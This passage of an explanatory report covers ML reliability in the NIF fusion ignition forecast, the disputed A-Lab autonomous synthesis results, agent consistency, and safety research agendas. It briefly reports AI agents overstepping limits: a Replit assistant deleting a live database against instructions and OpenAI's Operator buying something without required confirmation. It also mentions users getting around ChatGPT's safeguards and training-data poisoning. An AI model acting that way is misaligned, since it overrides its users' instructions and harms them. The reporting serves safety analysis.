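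2. **Train a surrogate.** The next step needs about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulation code. A neural network learned to reproduce the code's results quickly.
3. **Infer what happened in each past shot.** Nobody can measure the eight inputs directly, but instruments record the results, including the number of neutrons, the fuel's temperature and the shape of its hot center. Bayes' rule works backwards from results to inputs.
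4. **Combine the shots.** The team fitted one distribution to the inferred inputs of the August 2021 shot and its repeats. It describes how large each flaw tends to be, how much it varies, and which flaws occur together.
5. **Move to the new design.** The December 2022 shot would use 2.05 MJ and a slightly thicker capsule. With perhaps two weeks to make a forecast, the team could not run another 30,000 simulations. It ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used them to adjust the surrogate, a technique called transfer learning.
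6. **Calculate the forecast.** The team passed the distribution of flaws through the adjusted surrogate to get a distribution of energy yields. The probability of ignition is the share of that distribution above 2.05 MJ.

In step 3, if *x* stands for the eight inputs and *y* for the measurements, Bayes' rule is

p(*x*|*y*) ∝ p(*y*|*x*) × p(*x*)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the physicists considered each set of inputs before the shot. The term before it, the likelihood, is high when the surrogate's results for those inputs match the measurements. The software tries a long series of inputs, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. This produces a range of plausible flaws for the shot instead of a single best guess. For example, lopsidedness and mix can both lower the yield, so the data may fit a lot of lopsidedness and little mix, or the reverse.

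A bell curve fitted to the yields of past 1.9 MJ shots could not predict the yield of a 2.05 MJ shot with a thicker capsule. The team's method can make such a prediction because it estimates the spread of flaws from past experiments and then simulates their effect on the untried design.

### The forecast and the result

The team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the experiment. LLNL reports a 50.2% chance of ignition for the new design and 17.3% for the 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues report 48% and 7%. The estimates for the new design are close, but those for the old one differ by a factor of 2.5, which suggests that low probabilities were especially sensitive to the details of the analysis.

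On December 5, 2022, the shot released 3.15 MJ. Team leader Brian Spears recalled that the neutron count was towards the high end of the forecast's 50% probability range.

Spears and colleagues published the work in *Science* in 2025. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that the published model gave ignition a 74% chance. It also says that later changes to the model's physics raised its accuracy from 50% to 70%, which probably refers to the same probability. The revised physics may well be better, but the team knew by then that the shot had ignited, so the 74% isn't a forecast in the way the 50% is. Even if nobody adjusted the model to fit the result, researchers are more likely to keep a change that moves the prediction toward what they know happened.

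### What one success shows

It is tempting to conclude that the forecast was correct, but a 50% forecast would have been just as correct if the shot had failed. A single result can only favor one forecaster over another, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Suppose one forecaster said 70% and another said 50%. After a success, the evidence favors the first by

0.70 ÷ 0.50 = 1.4

Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally should now put 58% on the first and 42% on the second. A failure would have favored the second by a factor of about 1.7 (0.50 ÷ 0.30). The actual result favored the team by a factor of five over anyone who had put the chance of success at 10%, an estimate that would have been reasonable after more than 120 failures.

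Distinguishing a 70% chance of success from a 50% chance takes many shots. If the true chance were 70% every time, the evidence for a 70% forecast over a 50% forecast would grow by a factor of only about 1.09 per shot on average, and would take about 36 shots to reach 20 to 1. Measuring a 70% success rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 shots. At ten full-scale experiments a year, 36 shots would take roughly four years and 80 would take eight, and the laboratory changes its designs much faster than that.

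The team can learn more from each shot by testing the whole forecast. A distribution of yields also gives the probability of 1 MJ or 5 MJ, and half of all results should fall inside the 50% ranges. The surrogate also predicts temperature, shape and timing. These tests are not independent, since a very lopsided implosion spoils several measurements at once, but they provide more information than a yes-or-no result.

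LLNL physicist Kelli Humbird likewise said of the 2022 shot that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". The team then forecast later experiments. By November 2023, Kustowski and colleagues considered that further shots with 2.05 MJ had validated the predictions, although the abstract of their talk says more cautiously that these shots "begin to form a validation set". The shots are a fair test of the estimated variability but a weaker test of whether the method works on new designs.

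Forecasting three untested designs was more ambitious. The probabilities of ignition were 74%, 83% and 93%, and the 50% probability ranges were 1.9 to 8.6 MJ, 2.8 to 7.3 MJ and 6.0 to 9.9 MJ. The forecasts differed partly because some designs were more sensitive to flaws, so the team could use them to choose a dependable design over one that performs very well only under favorable conditions. Humbird and colleagues later made their first forecasts for shots with 2.2 MJ, which required extrapolating further from the 1.9 MJ data.

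Flaws in the target and laser pulse still affect results at higher yields. In April 2025, NIF released a record 8.6 MJ by repeating a design that had given 5 MJ, according to LLNL (2026). The laboratory attributes the improvement to a better target and better delivery of the laser pulse. Even with good physics, a forecast for that design would have needed a wide range of yields.

### When every simulation shares the same mistake

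The 30,000 simulations had different inputs but came from the same code, HYDRA. If HYDRA leaves out some of the physics, every simulation does too, and running more of them does not help. The spread of their results then reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the physics.

Fitting the simulations to experiments can hide such a mistake. Suppose an effect missing from the code removes 30% of the yield in every shot. The old design would give 2 MJ without losses, and mix removes 10%, so the real yield is 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 1.26 MJ. Mix is the only loss in the code, so the Bayesian analysis fits this yield perfectly by wrongly attributing a 37% loss to mix (2 × 0.63 = 1.26).

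The error appears when the design changes. Suppose the new design would yield 4 MJ without losses, and its thicker capsule halves the loss from mix. The analysis halves the entire 37% loss and predicts 4 × 0.815 = 3.26 MJ. In fact, only the mix loss halves, to 5%, and the 30% loss from other causes remains. The real yield is therefore 4 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 2.66 MJ, so the forecast is 23% too high. These numbers are invented, but the 2022 design did have a thicker capsule, which its designers expected to reduce contamination of the fuel.

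The measurements may not distinguish between the explanations. *Causal Multi-fidelity Surrogate Forward and Inverse Models for ICF Implosions* (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes fusion surrogates as often under-constrained, meaning that very different inputs lead to nearly the same outputs. Inputs inferred from a surrogate's output can therefore be far from the ones that produced it. The LLNL method partly addresses this by keeping a range of possible inputs, but the range includes only explanations the code can represent.

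Researchers can also correct a surrogate directly with experimental data. They first train the network on many simulations, then retrain part of it on the few real shots, so that it keeps the general pattern from the simulations but shifts its predictions towards the measurements. *New machine-learning tactic sharpens NIF shot predictions* (Kawamoto, 2021) reports that this reduced prediction errors from as high as 110% to less than 7%. In step 5 of the ignition forecast, by contrast, the team retrained the surrogate on new simulations, so any mistake in the simulation code carried over.

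This kind of correction works well for designs similar to the past shots. If the code overestimates the yield by 30% for all of them, the network can learn to subtract the excess even if the cause is unknown. But it has no data on how the excess changes at a higher laser energy or with a different capsule, and those are the cases for which a designer needs the forecast.

Another response is to allow openly for the chance that the physics is wrong. If *u* is that chance, then

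P(ignition) = (1 − *u*) × P(ignition if the code is right) + *u* × P(ignition if it is wrong)

For the design with a 93% forecast, suppose there is a 20% chance, *u*, of a serious mistake in the code, and that ignition would then have only a 30% chance. The overall probability of ignition is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 80%. Choosing *u* is difficult. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* treats the chance that none of the available models is correct as something to estimate, and uses forecasts of the laser energy needed for ignition as one of its cases. The history of such forecasts is evidence against a very small *u*, but it contains too few independent predictions to give a precise value.

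Experiments outside the familiar range are the best way to find a shared mistake. Another shot at 2.05 MJ could match the forecast because the inferred flaws compensated for the error, as in the mix example. A shot at 2.2 MJ, or with a very different capsule, would test the same inferred flaws against a result that the team had not used to choose them. The test is more demanding if the team publishes its forecast and the version of the code that produced it before the shot.

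## The A-Lab and other laboratories run by AI

A fusion shot is a good test of a forecast because the instruments count neutrons regardless of the prediction. An experiment is a weaker test when the software that plans it also decides whether it worked, as happens at the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. The lab's robots mix and bake powders to make inorganic compounds, while its software chooses the recipes and identifies the products. In 2023 its developers reported 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists soon argued that none of them were new.

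### From a computed crystal to the next attempt

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how the A-Lab works.

1. **Choose a target.** The Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, lists many compounds with no experimental record. Software selects those that should be stable or nearly so, meaning that they would gain little or no energy by splitting into other compounds. It also removes any that would react with air.
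2. **Propose a recipe.** A model trained on 33,343 published syntheses finds known materials similar to the target and adapts their ingredients. A second model suggests a temperature.
3. **Make the sample.** Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
4. **Measure it.** An instrument directs X-rays at the powder for eight minutes and records how strongly they scatter at each angle. The peaks in this diffraction pattern depend on how the atoms are arranged.
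5. **Interpret the pattern.** A neural network compares the peaks with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds. Another program adjusts the candidate structures until their calculated pattern matches the measured one, a technique called Rietveld refinement, and estimates how much of each compound the sample contains.
6. **Try again.** If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, the software plans another recipe based on the reactions it has seen so far.

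The last step worked well for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes produced two simpler phosphates that had little tendency to react further. The software then switched to ingredients that formed a different intermediate, and the yield rose to 75%.

The interpretation step had a much weaker basis. The refinement program was trained by reinforcement learning on only eight diffraction patterns, all of the same compound, and its developers tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. It was rewarded for bringing the calculated pattern closer to the measured one, but a wrong structure can also produce a close match.

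The neural network reports its confidence as the share of runs that give the same answer. It analyzes each pattern 100 times, each time switching off a random half of certain connections. But all the runs rely on the same training data. If the compound in the sample is not among the candidates, they can all give the same wrong answer, just as 30,000 fusion simulations can all contain the same mistake.

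### One compound examined closely

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's results. In one example, the A-Lab failed to make a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, but its researchers reground and reheated the sample by hand and then counted it as a success.

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the crystal structure of table salt. They mix in any proportion, with magnesium and nickel atoms scattered at random over the same sites, an arrangement called compositional disorder. The Materials Project instead predicted an ordered crystal, in which each nickel atom has a fixed place in a repeating pattern.

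X-rays can tell the two apart. Waves reflected from successive layers of a crystal reinforce each other when

*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* is the distance between identical layers, and *θ* is the angle between the X-rays and the layers. In the ordered crystal, layers that contain both metals alternate with layers that contain only magnesium, so identical layers are 4.2 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For a standard copper X-ray source, *λ* is 1.54 ångströms. This gives sin *θ* = 0.183 and a peak at 21.1° on the instrument's scale, which shows 2*θ*. In the disordered crystal every layer is the same on average, so identical layers are only 2.1 ångströms apart and there is no peak at 21.1°.

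The measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°. Its other peaks show that the repeating unit of the crystal is 4.203 ångströms wide, compared with 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. If the width changes in proportion to the composition, the share of nickel among the metal atoms is

(4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is close to the one quarter in the recipe, so the sample was almost certainly the ordinary disordered oxide, which other researchers had made by 1992.

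The A-Lab paper claimed the ordered structure, but the structure file that the team used for the fit also placed the metal atoms at random. The reasonably good fit was therefore not evidence for the predicted crystal. This matters to anyone who wants to use the material, because disorder can change a compound's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

### What the critics found

The original paper reported 41 successes from 58 targets, or 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024). Regrinding or using hotter furnaces added two more. In 36 of these 43 cases, the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36.

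| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows the predicted order | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

They concluded that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, 5% of its targets, and that all three were already in the literature. They found significant problems with the analysis of all of the 43 except CaFe₂P₂O₉.

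Leeman and colleagues did not have the original data files, so they reconstructed the patterns from published plots. They acknowledge that their fits are not definitive. Their analysis is strong evidence that the A-Lab paper had not proved its claims, but weaker evidence about what each sample contained.

Sometimes the A-Lab's X-ray measurements could not have shown whether a product was ordered or disordered. One target was an ordered oxide of lead, tin and antimony. Tin and antimony atoms differ by one electron and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions have nearly the same pattern. For a magnesium copper vanadate, the peak that would have shown order is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

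### The reply and the correction

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London and one of Leeman's co-authors, raised the first objections within days of publication, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data. He accepted that a person could fit the patterns better but said the aim had been "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve".

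Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the formal correction, *Author Correction*, in 2026. They report that they re-analyzed the patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake and classed four others as inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials".

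The A-Lab team reports 36 successes and Leeman and colleagues report no discoveries, partly because they define success differently. The A-Lab team counts a disordered version of a target as a success if it has the right composition and basic structure. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the laboratory made a new material. Mg₃NiO₄ is a success by the A-Lab team's definition, but it is not a new material. The two groups also disagree about the evidence, since the A-Lab team says that all 36 patterns can be fitted satisfactorily only if the target is included.

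The corrected paper still supports the useful claim that robots can carry out hundreds of syntheses with little human help and often obtain roughly the intended compound. It does not show that the A-Lab discovered anything. In a supplement, Szymanski and colleagues list earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 38 of the 42 compounds that the A-Lab team made or may have made, including the two that needed human help. They found no earlier report of the other four, but Leeman and colleagues had judged the original evidence for all four inadequate.

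### How a false success affects later experiments

The A-Lab stops working on a target once its software calculates that the target makes up more than half of the sample, so a false success ends the search. The software also stores the reactions it infers have occurred and uses them to skip recipes that it predicts will fail. This can remove up to 80% of the possible experiments for a target, but a mistake in one experiment can also affect the planning of others.

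One reaction in the database is recorded as producing the barium zirconium tin oxide Ba₂ZrSnO₆. Leeman and colleagues explained the sample better as a mixture of two leftover ingredients and two known compounds. If they are right, the reaction did not happen as recorded. Sepsis alerts cause a similar problem when they change the records that developers later use for training, but the A-Lab has no clinician who might notice.

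### What an independent check requires

To show that a sample contains a new material, chemists first have to try to explain its X-ray diffraction pattern with known compounds, including disordered ones and leftover ingredients. They should also measure which elements the material contains. This is difficult if the material makes up only half of the sample, because most of these measurements average over everything present. When X-rays cannot distinguish two arrangements of atoms, chemists need another method, such as neutron diffraction. Finally, they have to search the literature as well as the databases.

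Physicists at the University of Florida applied similarly strict criteria to 34 predicted compounds, which they tried to make by melting the ingredients in an electric arc. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) counted a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds passed. A fourth formed a new ordered structure, but not the predicted one. Ten attempts produced disordered versions of the target, and most of the rest produced mixtures or known compounds. The team found earlier reports of three targets only after a more thorough search. The Materials Project labeled one of these three "theoretical" even though the main database of experimental structures included it.

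The Florida result is not a direct estimate of how many of the A-Lab's targets were real, because the two groups worked with different chemistry. Success rates vary widely between families of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides.

Better predictions can prevent some of these failures. The Florida team used a model that estimates the probability of disorder from the composition alone. It gave a probability above 50% for nine of the ten targets that were disordered, and no more than 20% for the three new compounds. But it gave low probabilities for most of the targets that broke up into mixtures, so it predicts only one kind of failure.

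*Dara* (2025) presents a program that identifies compounds by testing multiple hypotheses against a diffraction pattern, which Leeman and colleagues said the A-Lab's analysis didn't do. Such a program can still miss the right explanation if its list of candidates leaves out disordered structures.

Many laboratories still rely on people to review results, which can cancel out the speed gained from automation. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day. If an expert needs two hours to analyze a diffraction pattern properly, reviewing them all would take 42 hours of work a day. Reviewing only the 41 claimed successes would have taken about five hours a day and caught false discoveries before publication, but it would have missed targets that the software wrongly recorded as failures. This approach also assumes the reviewer is better than the software, which may not remain true.

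### Results that nobody can repeat

Repeating the Mg₃NiO₄ synthesis would not have exposed the mistake, because the same ingredients would probably have produced the same oxide and led to the same wrong label. Repeating an experiment helps detect results that occurred, or seemed to occur, once but do not happen again.

Laboratories that run thousands of experiments are especially prone to overestimating their best result. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 equally good recipes, and each measurement has a random error of 10%. The top-scoring recipe will typically appear about 32% better than average through luck alone. Repeating that recipe several times and reporting only the new results removes this effect.

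The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to its automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins without living cells. Over more than 36,000 different reactions, the system cut the cost by 40% compared with a published benchmark, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). The cost of a protein is probably easier to check than the arrangement of atoms in a crystal, because another laboratory can follow the recipe and measure how much protein it gets.

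When an agent plans the work, its own behavior can also vary between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents based on 15 models by giving them the same tasks repeatedly. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second only 0.36. A laboratory could have people do the 20 tasks that the first agent fails. The second agent might fail any task, and an experiment made up of five such tasks would succeed only about a third of the time.

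Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order. This matters in chemistry because two procedures that reach the same temperature can yield different products, and nobody can repeat an experiment without knowing which procedure the agent used.

Researchers found that the reliability of AI agents improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose. Consistency and predictability, which includes calibration, needed the most work. The benchmarks tested general computer tasks, so they don't measure how often an agent would ruin an experiment. Newer models may be more consistent, but a laboratory adds sources of variation that a computer task lacks, such as damp powder or a worn pipette.

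### Physical faults and dangerous actions

A safeguard against dangerous actions has to work before the robot moves, because checking or repeating a result afterward is too late if the experiment starts a fire.

The faults reported at the A-Lab have been minor. Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, an average of about 3.9% of operations ended in an exception, meaning a device could not complete its task. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of these exceptions. Broken crucibles destroyed about 12 samples (0.5%). A fault pauses the affected task until a person deals with it, while the other stations keep working. Scientific American reports that at night a graduate student gets an alert and can try to fix a jam or spill remotely.

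These figures describe how well the equipment runs, but they are weak evidence about the risk of a serious accident. Even if none of the 2,455 samples had led to a fire or injury, the 3/*n* rule would rule out only rates above about one in 800 samples. At 21 experiments a day, that could still mean one accident every six weeks. The real risk is probably far lower, but the evidence for that is the laboratory's design rather than the number of samples without an accident.

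The A-Lab's developers limited the possible harm before the software made any choices. They excluded mercury, arsenic and radioactive elements, and avoided sulfides and other materials that are hard to handle. The robots wait until samples have cooled to 100 °C before removing them from a furnace. An error in the recipe model is therefore likely to waste a sample without hurting anyone. These limits serve the same purpose as the fixed rules in Purdue's reactor project.

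A language-model agent with access to a wider range of chemicals and instruments would need its own limits. Rabanser and colleagues describe two failures outside laboratories that show why instructing the agent isn't enough. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user. In a laboratory, an agent might similarly erase an instrument's records or start a reaction that a chemist had not approved.

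Benchmarks such as LabSafety Bench test whether language models recognize laboratory hazards. An agent that does not know which chemicals react violently should not choose reagents, so a poor score is a good reason to keep it away from the equipment. A good score is less informative, for the same reason that chatbots' scores on medical examinations did not predict how well they would advise the public. The agent may know that two liquids are dangerous together without knowing that someone has put one of them in the wrong bottle.

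Safety scores can also hide the cases that matter most. Rabanser and colleagues calculate theirs as

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity)

with a severity of 0.25 for minor violations and 1 for serious ones. An agent that forgets to label 4% of its vials scores 0.99 if that counts as minor. So does an agent that causes a serious accident in 1% of its tasks. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure rare disasters, but the safety score itself has a similar weakness. A language model also decides what counts as a violation, so one piece of software is again judging another.

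Engineers don't have to rely on that judgment for hazards they can state exactly. A separate switch can cut the power to a furnace above a set temperature, and a simple program can refuse any command that combines chemicals on a forbidden list. The list is easier to write for a laboratory that only bakes oxides and phosphates than for one where an agent can order new reagents and propose untried reactions.

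## Research agendas for safety-critical machine learning

A furnace cut-off switch and a reactor's protection system both limit the harm that an unreliable model can cause. Engineers designed each for one setting, so a hospital or grid operator can't simply copy them. Several groups have therefore proposed research on methods that would work in any field where a malfunction can hurt people. The most detailed proposal, a 2025 report by the National Academies, lists ten research gaps.

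### The case for a new engineering discipline

The National Academies argue that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that would draw on both safety engineering and machine learning, because the two fields work so differently. Safety engineers write down what each component must do, list the ways it could fail, and work out the consequences of each failure. Machine learning researchers usually start with an existing dataset and try to improve one model's accuracy on it.

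The usual method for calculating how often a component and its backup will both fail is still correct when the component is a neural network, but engineers lack the numbers to put into it. They can estimate a valve's failure rate from years of records. For a neural network, they have only an error rate on test data, which may not hold in use, and little evidence that its errors are independent of the backup's.

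This is more an argument for extending safety engineering than for replacing it. Whether researchers can supply the missing numbers matters more than whether the result counts as a new discipline, and most of the ten gaps concern how to supply them.

### Data requirements and benchmarks

A learned component's training examples serve as its specification, so the National Academies want engineers to write requirements for how much data to collect and how it must vary (gap 1). Engineers would analyze their existing data to see how it varies, and study the setting where the system will be used to list how the data could vary. For a sepsis model, the list might include small rural hospitals, winter and summer, and wards where nurses record vital signs only once a shift. Data on how people use a system are especially hard to collect. One method is the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person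 plays the part of the machine.

The committee also found few public datasets for safety-critical tasks (gap 2). It wants benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how much harm an error would cause in each. A model would pass only if its risk stayed below a set limit for all scenario frequencies within a given range.

A data specification would be an advance if meeting it predicted whether a model would stay accurate at hospitals that had supplied no data. Sepsis prediction would be a good test, because hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for Epic's revised model even after retraining it locally.

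### Learning under changing conditions

Most learning algorithms assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as past ones. The National Academies call for algorithms and theory that drop this assumption (gap 3). If scenario *s* makes up a share *p*ₛ of cases and errors in it cause an average harm *h*ₛ, the risk is

risk = Σ *p*ₛ*h*ₛ

The table uses invented numbers for two models that forecast electricity demand. Harm is the average daily cost of forecasting errors, in thousands of dollars.

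| Model | Harm on an ordinary day | Harm on a storm day | Risk if 2% of days are stormy | Risk if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| A on ordinary days, B in storms | 1 | 5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Standard training on data with 2% storm days would favor model A. If the operator can tolerate a risk of at most 4, model A becomes unacceptable once storms occur on more than about 16% of days. Distributionally robust learning, which minimizes the worst risk over a range of possible mixes, would favor model B. But model B does three times as much harm on ordinary days, and the committee warns that such models can be too conservative. The committee expects better results from systems that adapt in real time by mixing models or switching between them.

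Switching works only if the system recognizes a storm soon enough. The goal is therefore a system that detects changes itself and keeps its risk below the limit for every mix in the range. A test in which researchers tell the system which scenario it is in would leave out detection, which is the hardest part.

### Shortcuts and explanations

A model can learn a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no causal connection to it. The National Academies want practical ways to prevent shortcuts or at least detect them (gap 4). Their ultimate goal is for every relationship a model learns to have a causal basis.

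That goal makes sense if "causal basis" includes a disease's effects as well as its causes. Sepsis causes fever, so the link between them should hold at any hospital. The original Epic model relied on antibiotic orders, which was less sound because doctors' ordering habits can differ between hospitals.

Developers who foresee a shortcut can collect data in which it fails. Methods that learn causal relationships directly often need controlled interventions, such as changing one condition and holding the rest fixed, which may not be allowed in a hospital or reactor. The committee therefore also wants better explanations of individual predictions (gap 5). Some tools show which features or parts of an image led to an output, and others find the training examples that influenced it. Both can help people find shortcuts but take a lot of labor.

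Researchers could measure progress by planting a shortcut in a large model's training data and asking a second team to find it without being told what to look for. A harder test would be to run the tool on the original Epic model and its records. Kamran and colleagues found that the model depended on clinicians' orders because they already suspected it, so a useful tool would have to find this dependence without that hint.

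### Uncertainty about complex outputs

Methods for stating uncertainty work best when the output is one number or one label. But a medical imaging system may predict a tumor's position, shape and volume, and a surrogate model of a power grid may predict the voltage at every bus. The National Academies found no general method for representing uncertainty about such outputs (gap 6) or for calibrating it (gap 7).

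Calibrating a separate interval for each predicted value does not ensure that all the intervals are correct at once. Suppose a surrogate model gives a 90% interval for the voltage at each of 118 buses in a power grid. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 118 intervals are correct is 0.9¹¹⁸, or about four in a million. To guarantee that all are correct 90% of the time, however the errors are related, each interval could be wrong in only one case in 1,180. Conformal prediction would then need at least 1,179 calibration examples, and the intervals would be wide. Engineers could instead calibrate on the largest of the 118 errors in each example, which takes far fewer examples, but the simplest version gives every bus an interval wide enough for the bus with the largest errors.

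Another common approach is to fit a multidimensional bell curve, but the committee says this is often a poor match. For example, if a power line is equally likely to carry 80 megawatts or be switched off, the fitted curve peaks at 40 megawatts, which will not happen.

A general solution would let engineers use one method for both a tumor's outline and a grid's voltages. Its ranges would have to contain the whole true answer as often as promised and still be narrow enough to guide a decision.

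### Verification

The National Academies judge that current verification methods are "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models (gap 8). Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, but the benchmarks use small image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As with grid surrogates, the number of cases to check can grow exponentially, and large networks need more memory than current tools can use efficiently.

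At the end of 2024, the committee considered it infeasible to scale existing methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models. AI has since made proofs about ordinary software much easier, but the largest network in Giraud's grid study had only 750 hidden neurons, and its bounds were still too loose for a real grid. Foundation models have billions of parameters. Guarantees for models of that size would require a new method, so the committee also asks for approaches that do more than scale up existing ones.

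Another obstacle, besides size, is that proofs about small pixel changes don't cover rain or fog. The committee suggests training a generative model to imitate the effects of such weather and then proving that the network gives the right answer for all the effects the model can generate. The proof would apply to real weather only to the extent that the model imitates it accurately.

Verifying a larger neural network would have limited value if the verified property were of little use. A proof that a small surrogate network for a 793-bus grid keeps every voltage within a few percent of its limits would be more valuable.

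### Evaluation of whole systems

Researchers mostly evaluate the model alone, although patients and grid operators depend on the whole system. The National Academies call for methods to evaluate complete systems from development through daily operation (gap 9) and found little guidance for the period after a system enters use. They also call for metrics for particular tasks and conditions (gap 10), because a general performance score is usually not enough to judge safety.

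Sweden's breast screening trial was this kind of evaluation because it tested radiologists and software together. But it took years, so developers also need faster tests that predict the results of such trials. Medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with chatbots. The chatbots scored highly on the questions, but the people who used them did not do as well.

### People, attackers and scientific claims

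*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a February 2025 workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and others. The participants shared many of the National Academies' concerns but gave more attention to what "safe" means. It can mean that a system stays within set limits, that it withstands attacks, or that its users understand what it will do. The harm also depends on the setting. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home.

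The participants want specification languages that can combine absolute and statistical requirements. A drug pump, for instance, might have to stay below a maximum rate at all times and keep 95% of patients within a target range. For health care, they also want statistical methods that let developers retrain a model on new patients without weakening its evaluation. Engineers would need the same methods to retrain a reactor controller without losing the evidence from its earlier operation.

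In June 2026 the NSF joined the US defense research agency DARPA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in a program for university researchers. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out the program's research agenda, which the agencies plan to update every six months. They designed the agenda for national security and chose problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve. Its three parts cover interpretability, adversarial robustness, and control, which concerns ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

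The interpretability work would go further than the explanations in the National Academies' agenda. DARPA and its partners want to know which internal mechanisms cause a decision, so that operators can predict what a model will do under stress. They also want to trace failures that develop over many steps, even when investigators can't see inside the model. Automated explanations could reduce the labor, but they might sound convincing without being true, so each would need checking.

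"Adversarial robustness" here means withstanding a deliberate attack. This is harder in one respect than withstanding bad weather, because an attacker looks for a model's weakest point. The frequency of past failures is therefore a poor guide to future ones. The agencies note that manipulating a few training files can create a hidden weakness. They also want continuously learning systems to distinguish ordinary distribution shift from data planted by an attacker. A hospital or grid operator that retrains its models on new records would need the same ability.

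The agenda's most unusual problem is how to evaluate scientific AI that surpasses the experts who check its work. In mathematics, a proof checker can confirm a proof that no person understands. No equivalent exists for claims about new materials or drugs, where the evidence may be incomplete or take years to arrive. The agencies propose structured expert reviews, AI judges and, for each result, a record of evidence that others can inspect.

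The judges also need testing. Researchers could plant 50 errors in a set of AI-written studies and count how many a judge finds. If it finds 40, it might catch about 80% of real errors, but only if the planted errors are as easy to notice as the real ones. An AI system that surpasses its reviewers may make errors that nobody would think to plant. Experiments that don't depend on the system's own interpretation avoid this problem, although they can be slow. The A-Lab's critics could challenge its claims because anyone can reanalyze its X-ray patterns.

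### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in the most dangerous systems, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They propose that developers give a quantitative guarantee, which would have three parts:

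- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

A simple example, with invented numbers, is a neural network that controls a drug pump. In the world model, a patient's body removes the drug at a rate equal to the drug's concentration times the patient's clearance, which is between 2 and 6 liters an hour. The specification requires the concentration never to exceed 8 milligrams per liter. A mechanical limit prevents the pump from delivering more than 10 milligrams an hour.

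At a concentration of 5 milligrams per liter, even the patient with the lowest clearance removes 2 × 5 = 10 milligrams an hour, which is the most the pump can deliver. A concentration that starts below 5 therefore never rises above it. This holds for any sequence of settings, so the proof doesn't require examining the neural network. Engineers call such a boundary a barrier, and real systems need far more complicated ones.

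The guarantee depends on the world model. A patient with failing kidneys might have a clearance of only 1 liter an hour, and the concentration could then reach 10. Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect this kind of doubt. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system proven safe in the model will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least

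(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

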